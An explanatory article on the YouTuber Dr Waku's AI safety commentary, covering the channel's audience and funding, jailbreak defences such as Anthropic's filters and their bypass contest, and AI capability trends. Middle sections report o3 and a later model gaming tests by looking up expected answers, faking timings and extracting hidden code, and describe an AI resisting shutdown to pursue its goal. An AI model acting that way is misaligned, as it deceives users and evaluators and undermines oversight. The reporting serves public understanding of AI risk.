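# Dr Waku's YouTube videos on AI safety and existential risk

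## The channel, its maker and its audience

Dr Waku is a YouTube creator who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to a general audience, especially how it could do serious harm. The channel opened in April 2023 and mixes explainers, AI news and interviews with experts. By its second anniversary it had 28,600 subscribers, which is small for YouTube. AISafety.com, a website that helps newcomers enter the field of AI safety, lists it among its recommended channels.

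Much of what Dr Waku discusses belongs to AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because the systems pursue goals of their own. The field is broad. *Exploration 5.2*, course material from Oregon State University, counts bias, data privacy and accountability as safety topics, along with malicious use and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects). Dr Waku's posts focus heavily on malicious use and existential risk.

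A few other terms come up constantly. A language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it, and today's chatbots run on such models. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Much AI safety work stems, roughly, from the fear that companies will get from language models to AGI and beyond before anyone knows how to align AI reliably.

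### Who Dr Waku is

Dr Waku's Bluesky profile reads "YouTuber, AI research scientist, computer science PhD" and lists no university or employer. The ControlAI Podcast's *Intro to AI Security with Dr Waku*, an interview about the security of language models, introduces its guest as an AI research scientist and YouTuber. AISafety.com's entry for the channel repeats the Bluesky description almost word for word. Neither is an independent check. The claim is plausible, since Dr Waku's posts discuss chip specifications and research benchmarks with some ease, but viewers have only Dr Waku's word for the doctorate and would do better to look at the arguments.

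Dr Waku also takes part in the AI safety world as well as reporting on it. In November 2024 Dr Waku asked Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, for a place on a list of Bluesky accounts connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI risk. A month later Dr Waku promoted an AI security forum in Paris, which expected about 150 specialists in safety, policy and cybersecurity, and invited interested followers to get in touch. The channel therefore looks at AI risk from inside the community that worries about it most, though these ties don't show that Dr Waku shares all of those groups' beliefs.

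### What the channel offers

Dr Waku's stated subject is "how AI will affect all of us and society as a whole", which is broader than safety. Dr Waku's Bluesky posts, which probably track the same interests as the videos, cover Amazon's AI chips, the share of venture capital going to AI companies, new tests of AI research ability, the renaming of a US government institute and a forthcoming book on extinction risk. Some are single remarks, and others are threads of up to ten posts that explain an idea step by step, often starting from an analogy. In June 2025, for example, Dr Waku explained the failure rate of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, by comparing it to radioactive decay.

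Dr Waku posts news commentary quickly, which can lead to small errors. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, Dr Waku posted the same day about what outside testers had found, but called the models "o4 and o3-mini". The slip is trivial, and the testers' finding, which Dr Waku quoted directly, had the right name in it. Still, such slips are to be expected in same-day commentary by one person, so details in the news posts are worth checking before repeating them. The explainers also stay useful for longer. An account of what alignment means is about as useful now as it was in 2023, whereas a post about the best model of spring 2025 is mostly of historical interest.

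### The audience

Dr Waku marked the channel's two-year anniversary on 5 April 2025, which puts its start at 5 April 2023, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the anniversary post, Dr Waku thanked viewers, said the channel had been life-changing, and reported 28,600 subscribers and 1.25 million views. On 20 November 2024, Dr Waku had put the subscriber count at 24,000.

The channel added about 4,600 subscribers in the four and a half months between November and April, or roughly 1,000 a month, compared with about 1,200 a month over its first nineteen months. Growth was steady, perhaps slowing a little, though the 24,000 is a round number, so the difference might be partly noise. Views averaged about 52,000 a month across the two years.

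That comes to about one subscriber for every 44 views, which looks like a good rate. By comparison, Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and hosts the podcast The Inside View, reported that a TikTok clip with 1.4 million views brought in about 11,000 followers, or one for every 127 views. Trazzi gave the figure in the comments on *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. One clip on another platform is a weak benchmark, and people only half watch TikTok as they scroll. But one would expect such a gap if Dr Waku's viewers mostly come because they already want to hear about AI.

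The latest firm figures are totals from April 2025. They don't show whether the views came evenly or mostly from two or three popular videos, as is common on YouTube. The difference matters for judging the audience, because a steady 52,000 views a month would indicate a following, while a couple of popular videos among many that few people watched would mainly reflect luck with the recommendation system.

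### Money

Advertising probably hasn't paid for much of this. A creator commenting on *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* estimated that YouTube ads on longer videos pay roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views. At that rate, 1.25 million views would earn $3,750 to $12,500, or about $150 to $520 a month over two years, before any costs. The same creator estimated that sponsorships pay five to ten times more, for those who can get them. The analysis itself found that most AI safety channels don't turn a profit and rely on donations.

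On 20 November 2024, Dr Waku announced on Bluesky an appeal to cover the expected costs of making videos in 2025. The appeal was on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects, and the announcement set no target. Dr Waku's Manifund profile shows a balance of zero, no project, and no incoming money apart from Dr Waku's own deposits. Most likely, the appeal raised nothing there or Dr Waku withdrew it. Dr Waku might have received money in other ways, such as direct gifts from viewers, which the profile wouldn't record.

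There's no sign of a grant from a safety organisation either. In March 2025 Dr Waku told other creators that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, was funding videos through its Digital Media Accelerator, and offered to collaborate or share tips. Recommending the scheme isn't evidence that Dr Waku had received money from it.

The traceable money went from Dr Waku to other people's projects. Manifund records five gifts, totalling $420, over about a year. Two editions of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out safety research, received $300. Another $100 was seed funding for the AI Governance Exchange, which focuses on China. The last two gifts were $10 each, one to 80,000 Hours and one towards a series of 52 videos and podcasts on alignment, which Manifund lists among Trazzi's projects. Dr Waku called Trazzi's plan "a great project",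 although its videos would compete for much the same viewers, and wrote of having "benefited greatly" from a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser. The gifts are tiny, but they suggest that Dr Waku cares about the cause and would like more people to make these videos.

### Standing among AI safety educators

*Media channels* (2026), AISafety.com's page of places to learn about AI safety, listed Dr Waku as of its 11 March 2026 update. The site's team said in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they list their "top recommended sources". The entry is therefore an endorsement, but a mild one, because the page has more than a dozen YouTube entries and dozens of blogs, books and newsletters.

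The descriptions on *Media channels* help place Dr Waku among other channels that cover AI. Robert Miles explains technical alignment, and Rational Animations makes animated films about AI safety and other causes. AI in Context, which 80,000 Hours produces, tells "cinematic stories" about AI and where it's heading, while AI Explained covers developments as they happen. Dr Waku does some technical explanation and some coverage of new developments, adds interviews, and gives more room to effects on society. This range makes the channel a reasonable starting point for someone who doesn't yet know which part of the subject interests them, but it also leaves the channel without an obvious speciality.

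Dr Waku's reach is well below that of the best-known AI safety YouTubers. Miles, commenting on *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, reported that people had spent 773,130 hours watching his channel, or about 46 million minutes. Dr Waku's 1.25 million views would have had to average 37 minutes each to match that total. But Miles had been making videos for about ten years, and Dr Waku's figure covers two, so about seven and a half minutes per view would match Miles's watch time per year. The analysis assumes that people watch about a third of a video, so Dr Waku's videos would need to be about 22 minutes long, which is long for an explainer but not absurd. Watch time for interviews is harder to estimate, since viewers watched only 12% of the length of Trazzi's most popular podcasts.

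This comparison favours Dr Waku in one respect, because it leaves out Miles's videos on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Miles estimated that those account for another 97 million minutes, about twice the total for his own channel. A small educator can apparently gain more from guest appearances on a big channel than from years of uploading to their own.

The other two channels have much larger budgets. Rational Animations put its funding at $4,395,132. AI in Context spent about $126,000 on a single film, counting staff time, and a commenter on the same analysis calculated that the film had drawn about 36 views per dollar. That implies about 4.5 million views by September 2025, more than three times the total for Dr Waku's whole channel in its first two years. Dr Waku, who makes regular videos alone on a small income, was unlikely to match that number.

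Views are only one measure of a channel's influence. While preparing the analysis, its lead author asked about fifty people which AI safety creators they watched or liked. All of them named Miles first, though other channels had far more views, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Trazzi objected that Miles was for years almost the only person making such videos, so people would think of him first however much influence he had. The author conceded that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and the safety community. Trazzi's objection is a good one about the poll, but it doesn't account for the three people who credited Miles's videos for their careers. If a video's main value lies in the occasional viewer who changes jobs, then Dr Waku's channel, with 28,600 subscribers, many of them presumably interested in computing, could matter more than its size suggests,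 though whether it has had that effect on anyone is an open question.

Few named sources have assessed the channel itself, and the clearest assessment is AISafety.com's recommendation. Critics tend to target the whole genre. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were trying to recruit video creators, mostly science educators and people who already post about AI, and had approached the hosts of the science channel Veritasium. Some of the groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others mainly want the public to realise that time may be short. According to the newspaper, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole. They think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world.

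Dr Waku is a poor fit for the story of the recruited influencer. By November 2024 the channel already presented itself as being about AI safety, and its maker was asking for money to keep it going. The experts' objection is stronger, but it concerns only imminent danger and existing technology. A person can accept all of it and still worry about the systems that companies are trying to build next.

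## Kinds of AI risk and the security of language models

On 15 March 2025, Dr Waku wrote on Bluesky that the term "AI safety" has several confusing meanings, and suggested sorting them by where any malicious goals come from. If there are no malicious goals, the problem is robustness. If the goals come from a human, it's misuse risk, and if they come from the AI, it's existential risk.

One AI safety researcher may be trying to make medical software reliable on blurry scans, while another tries to stop a chatbot from explaining nerve agents, and a third worries that a future system will resist its operators. A newcomer who hears all of this called "AI safety" could reasonably wonder what the term means. Dr Waku's question is useful to hear early on because it quickly separates these problems and hints at how to address each one. Better testing helps with unreliable software but does nothing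 about criminals, who also benefit from a reliable chatbot. Controls on users do little about an AI with harmful goals of its own, which is an alignment problem.

Many cases are easy to classify. Someone who tricks a chatbot into helping with a crime is misusing it, because the person, not the chatbot, has the malicious goal. A chatbot that makes up a drug dose in answer to an honest question has a robustness problem. The terms can be confusing, though, because researchers often use "robustness" to mean resistance to attack. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, calls "jailbreak robustness" a key safety requirement. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model break the rules its developer set, so Dr Waku would presumably classify that work under misuse.

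### Cheating without malice

Reward hacking is harder to classify. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing what the people who set the task wanted. In April 2025, Dr Waku wrote a seven-part thread about a case that METR had found in OpenAI's o3. METR is a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) has the detailed numbers.

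In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The program also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

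How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR caught o3 reward hacking in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, its collection of software tasks, but in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Overall, the behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench. METR suspects this is because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, though the RE-Bench tasks may also just be harder. These rates are for a pre-release version of o3, but METR saw similar results on the released version. The rates are probably underestimates, because METR used two methods to detect cheating and, in a check on another model, each missed cases that the other caught.

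On a literal reading of Dr Waku's scheme, o3's cheating was a robustness problem, because nobody involved had a malicious goal. That description fits older cases, such as METR's example of an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and had no way of knowing what its designers intended. But o3 could often say what the user wanted, and did something else anyway. On some tasks, though, it reliably judged that its cheating was fine, and METR allows that models may treat some tests as games in which odd solutions count. METR describes the models as apparently "misaligned with the user's goals", which puts the cause much closer to Dr Waku's category of existential risk, even though the harm so far is mostly annoyance.

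METR worries more about training. Developers train these models partly by rewarding high scores, so training reinforces any cheating that scores well. The obvious fix, having a second model detect and penalise cheating, also rewards cheating subtle enough to escape notice, so METR would rather developers repair the scoring function each time a model finds a way to exploit it. Under the obvious fix, a model that started without malice could learn to hide what it's doing. What Dr Waku calls a robustness problem might then become the kind of problem that people who fear existential risk have in mind.

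### Objections to the division

The word "malicious" is misleading, because an AI could be very dangerous without wishing anyone harm. Connor Leahy, a campaigner on AI risk, gave the standard argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, more intelligence and more knowledge of one's environment. A very intelligent system will therefore tend to seek these things whatever its goal, and by default it will disempower other intelligent beings in its way. Leahy's example is a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The usual moral is that a clever enough robot has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't deliver the coffee once it is off.

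The argument depends heavily on "by default", and o3's cheating is only weak support for it, since o3 pursued high scores rather than power. But the cheating does show that a model can knowingly act against a user's wishes without ill will. The argument is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Dr Waku has probably come across it, having told followers about the book two months after posting the division.

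A separate problem is that "existential" describes how bad an outcome is, while "misuse" describes how it came about. Oregon State University's course material lists misalignment and malicious use as sources of existential risk, which seems right. People who used AI to design and release a sufficiently deadly virus would be misusing it, and they might also end civilisation.

Some scenarios belong in both categories. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described one in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. In his scenario, one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. Roughly ten minds then decide almost everything, and whoever controls them no longer needs other people. If a few executives or officials use that control to seize power, the malicious goals are human. Kokotajlo added that nobody can yet choose what those minds value,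 because nobody has solved alignment. The ten minds might therefore pursue goals that no human gave them.

The best defense of Dr Waku's division is that it is a teaching aid. Dr Waku introduced it with "I like to break it down", as one would introduce a rule of thumb, and a short post has no room for a second dimension. Someone who learns to ask who wants the harm has learned something useful and can learn the exceptions later. This defense mostly works, but viewers may find it hard to give up the picture of a malicious machine, and could easily dismiss the whole subject when they learn that language models don't hate anyone. Replacing "malicious" with "harmful" and "existential risk" with "misalignment" would avoid most of this problem without lengthening the post.

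### Why jailbreaks may be impossible to rule out

Most of Dr Waku's writing on the security of language models concerns misuse. On 19 March 2025, Dr Waku argued that it is "likely impossible to fully defend an LLM [large language model] against jailbreaks".

The argument is based on how language models receive instructions. A company that builds a product on a language model normally writes rules for it, such as a ban on giving medical advice. The software combines these rules with the user's message into a single text, the prompt, and the model predicts what should come next. Labels in the prompt mark who wrote each part, but the model processes them along with the rest of the text. An ordinary banking website, by contrast, runs a password check before it shows an account, and customers cannot get past the check through persuasion. A language model has only a learned tendency to give the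 company's rules more weight than the user's requests. Dr Waku therefore concluded that "there is no way of enforcing rules" and thinks that confusion over whose instructions take precedence can never be fully resolved.

METR's experiments with o3 suggest that written rules can fail even when nobody is attacking the model. On one task where o3 tended to cheat, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. This differs slightly from the failure Dr Waku described, because there was no confusion about who was in charge. Most likely, habits from training outweighed the instruction. But if a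 model can disregard a plain request from a legitimate user, it's hard to see how a rule in a prompt could guarantee compliance.

Dr Waku's interview with Max Winga, the host of The ControlAI Podcast, covered two further reasons for concern. The way developers train language models creates weaknesses of its own, and there is a growing threat from well-funded and highly focused bad actors who can use current models. A government or a criminal group might be able to find a weakness that takes months of skilled work to uncover, which a casual attacker is unlikely to do.

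AI companies don't really dispute the basic problem. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2025 that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier, and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. Ten years without a solution makes Dr Waku's "likely" look reasonable, though it doesn't prove that no solution exists.

Developers have two main replies, the first of which is to train models to rank their instructions. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to follow a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflict. Dr Waku's claim that all instructions in a prompt exist at the same level is therefore too simple. Still, the ranking is a learned tendency, and training can make failures rarer without ruling them out.

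Pushing the training harder can also make a model less useful, because it may refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini, it measured how well they refused forbidden requests, including a set of especially difficult ones, and checked whether they also refused harmless ones, such as translating a sentence that mentions a bomb.

### Anthropic's filters

The other reply is to put separate filters around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Claude. One filter checks what the user writes. A second checks Claude's answer as it appears, and estimates after every word or piece of a word how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the software cuts the answer off. Both filters are language models. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution"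 that lists permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. They then had another model generate large numbers of examples of each.

This answers part of Dr Waku's argument. The cut-off is ordinary software, so the system does enforce this rule, and the user can't persuade it to make an exception. But a filter can still misjudge text that an attacker has shaped. An attacker now has to get past the filters as well as Claude's own training, which is much harder but not obviously impossible. In Anthropic's automated test, 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks worked on Claude without the filters and 4.4% worked with them. The filters increased the computation required by 23.7%.

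Dr Waku used this system as a cautionary tale on 18 March 2025, the day before making the general argument. Dr Waku said that Anthropic made the technique for Claude 3.7 and announced that 3,000 hours of jailbreaking had failed to break it. Anthropic then opened a public contest, Dr Waku said, and someone built a universal jailbreak within three weeks. This account is broadly correct, but some of its details are wrong.

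Both the original tests and the contest used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dr Waku also called the filters an alignment technique, which is a loose use of the term because they block Claude's answers without changing its goals, though Anthropic's own website also lists the work under "Alignment".

The figure of 3,000 hours is sound and slightly cautious. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Over two months, 183 of them actively took part. The researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a low estimate of 3,242. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Dr Waku says the effort failed to break the system, which is fair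 if "break" means finding a universal jailbreak, but attackers did extract some harmful information.

Dr Waku gives three weeks, but the contest lasted one, from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, nobody got through all eight in the first five days, and four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. Dr Waku's mistake made the defence sound stronger than it was.

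The story is also misleading in a subtler way, because it suggests that the filters held for a long time and then suddenly failed. The 339 people in the contest spent about 3,700 hours in total, so they did roughly as much work in a week as the earlier group had done in two months. They also probably faced a different system. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic had since built a more lenient version that covered only chemical weapons, as the contest did. The contest was also easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told people at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the chemistry. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them. The claim that the filters could stop every universal jailbreak is still wrong, but Anthropic had said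 from the start that they might not.

### Jailbreak defences in 2026

Anthropic has improved the filters since. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that further testing of the original design had found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Their new system judges each answer together with the question that prompted it, because a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. A check that takes very little compute screens every conversation using signals from inside Claude as it writes, and passes suspicious ones to a filter that takes more. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak. The system flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the older design.

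That is a big improvement, but 1,700 hours is less than half the time spent on the 2025 contest, so the clean record is only limited evidence so far. Official testers also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but expert attackers outside the official programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. These attackers seem similar to the well-funded, focused adversaries that Dr Waku discussed with Winga. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

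How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about novices, who would need reliable and detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Filters that occasionally fail might still stop such a person. Jailbreaks can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of jailbreak to a model that normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The filters are less likely to stop an expert who needs help with a single missing step, or a novice who gets a working jailbreak from someone more skilled. So they can be well worth having even if Dr Waku is right that a full defence is out of reach.

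In June 2026, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with heavy safeguards. About a week later, Wilson (2026) reported in *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks*, an episode of the security podcast Risky Business Features, that people had already bypassed at least some of the restrictions. The White House responded with an export control directive on the models, citing national security.

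## How fast AI is advancing and how likely catastrophe is

Flaws in a safeguard matter more when the model is more capable, and Dr Waku expects AI to be very capable. On 28 May 2025, Dr Waku wrote that AI differs from other technologies because, as well as making existing work faster and cheaper, it adds "another, faster feedback loop of reasoning and intelligence beyond the human brain".

Research is probably the clearest example. A scientist tests an idea, thinks about the result and comes up with a better idea. A microscope or a spreadsheet speeds up the testing, but the speed of human thought still limits this loop. An AI system that interprets the result and chooses the next test removes that limit. When the research is about AI, the loop can also improve the AI system doing the research. People call this recursive self-improvement, and many of the more alarming forecasts depend on it.

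A sceptic could reply that machines have done some reasoning outside the brain for decades, and that chess programs did not change most people's lives. Dr Waku had partly anticipated this objection in March 2025, when complaining about moving goalposts. When researchers invented search algorithms such as A*, Dr Waku wrote, people soon dismissed them as "just search". AI's victories at chess, Jeopardy and Go made the news and then came to seem normal.

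I think the complaint that people keep moving the goalposts for AI is only half right, because some of the goalposts deserved to move. Many people once assumed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat a chess champion. Deep Blue did it in 1997 but could do nothing else, so it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe how AI researchers have repeatedly changed their view of what intelligence is. They also doubt that benchmark curves can settle whether the recent acceleration is a new kind of progress or just the result of more spending.

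### Three growth rates

On 24 March 2025, Dr Waku posted three rates of progress without giving sources. Algorithmic gains double every eight months, the compute used grows tenfold every two years, and the length of tasks that AI agents can perform doubles every seven months. (Compute means the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI.)

The seven-month figure comes from a paper that METR published the same month. The eight-month figure matches a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though its data were consistent with anything from five to fourteen months. The origin of the compute figure is less clear. It works out to growth of about 3.2 times a year, slower than the four to five times a year that Epoch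 estimated in 2024 for training the leading models.

Algorithmic efficiency doubles three times in two years, an eightfold gain. If this multiplies with a tenfold increase in compute, the total gain is 80-fold, so a developer could train a model that would have needed 80 times the original compute with the old algorithms. The length of tasks AI can complete doubles about 3.4 times in the same period, growing about elevenfold. That growth should not be multiplied by the 80-fold gain, because it results from the extra compute and better algorithms.

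All of this assumes that the rates stay constant, and the uncertainty compounds quickly. Epoch's range for algorithms alone implies a gain of between 3 and 28 times over two years. Multiplying the gains also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace regardless of compute. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, points out in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that some algorithms may only emerge at larger scales, so a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too. A model with 80 times the effective compute also isn't 80 times as clever by any known measure.

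The task-length trend at least measures something people care about. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and that METR had seen no evidence of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so a good fit so far is little help in predicting when growth might level off.

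### The half-life of an AI agent

Dr Waku's June 2025 thread on radioactive decay opens by stating, without qualification, that AI agents have a half-life. The analysis behind this claim is almost certainly *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who used METR's data to ask why agents do worse on longer tasks.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that it predicts an agent will complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the agent runs. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human working time. If so, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day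 task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model implies that an agent with a time horizon of one hour succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than about 19 minutes. For 90% the limit is about 9 minutes, and for 99% it's about 52 seconds. This helps explain how an agent can do very well in a demonstration and still be too unreliable for a job where mistakes have serious consequences.

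Ord's suggested mechanism is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from their mistakes. Ord's model fits METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is within the noise. Across the AI models that Ord examined, the half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Dr Waku's opening post is more confident than Ord, who didn't run a formal statistical comparison and called the results "merely suggestive".

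The model fits human results less well. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. They may have been better at noticing and fixing mistakes. Or the group may have mixed strong and weak performers, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant failure rate.

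I think a bigger problem is that tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR, which normally runs each task six times, found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the odds of success, GPT-5 should have passed every run on fewer than 7% of those tasks and failed every run on fewer than 5%. Ord anticipated that some tasks might be easier per minute than others, and each task could still have its own constant failure rate. But the half-life is less useful for predicting whether an agent will finish a particular job than the formula suggests.

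### Dr Waku's rates against the results of late 2026

Task length has grown much faster than the doubling every seven months that Dr Waku cited. At that rate, the time horizon would have risen from 59 minutes in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, task length grew about fortyfold in twenty months, rather than sevenfold.

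The "week" is a rough number. METR had warned in May that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it added much longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cheating adds to the difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup, and the time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Still, even 16 hours would be more than double what the seven-month rate predicted.

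A more serious worry is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Most are self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, and METR compares the agents with skilled people who are new to the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, although they were growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

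METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar puzzles. Dr Waku might see the new judgment tasks as more moving goalposts. In a sense they are, but METR added them because models had outgrown the old tasks, and anyone choosing an AI for work would want to know both results.

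Models do less well on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues more broadly against extrapolating from METR's chart. He estimates from the trend that the best models should have reached 80% success on 26.7-hour tasks by September, but data from inside OpenAI and Google gave horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

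Naam's 26.7-hour figure comes from converting a different capability index into METR's units, so the exact ratios are uncertain. A minority of impossible requests could also sharply lower an 80% horizon, which is one of the reader objections Naam lists. But the gap is so large that I doubt these problems explain all of it.

The same data fit the half-life model poorly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. If their failure rate were constant, they should reach 80% on tasks of roughly 35 to 70 minutes. If Naam's 12-minute figure describes the same agents, they fail at short tasks far more often than the model predicts. Success in messy work seems to depend heavily on the particular task.

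### Is the faster loop already running?

When OpenAI released the benchmark PaperBench on 2 April 2025, Dr Waku explained that the AI has to understand a cutting-edge AI paper, write the code and run the experiments from scratch: "In other words, AI must become an (AI) research scientist." The benchmark uses 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference and splits the work of replicating them into 8,316 parts that a grader can mark separately. In OpenAI's first tests, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with about 27% for OpenAI's o1.

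Dr Waku's description is a little generous, because a research assistant who replicates a paper is working on a question someone else chose, with a method already shown to work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

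The strongest evidence for Dr Waku's loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

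A doubling of speed falls short of an explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating. That would require better AI to produce more research effort, and that effort to produce still better AI, without some other input running short. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that limited compute would hold research back, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but regards a runaway loop as "far from inevitable". Dr Waku's post of May 2025 has so far proved a good description of where AI was going, but it is much less certain whether the loop will keep speeding up once people are no longer part of it.

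### How likely is catastrophe?

Dr Waku's Bluesky posts between November 2024 and June 2025 don't appear to include a date for AGI or a p(doom) (a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). A video may include one or both.

On 16 May 2025, Dr Waku told followers about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that was due out that September. The thread's first post described the book's subject as existential risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and called Yudkowsky one of the best-known figures in AI safety. The announcement doesn't show whether Dr Waku accepts the title's claim, which is much stronger than the claim that AI is dangerous.

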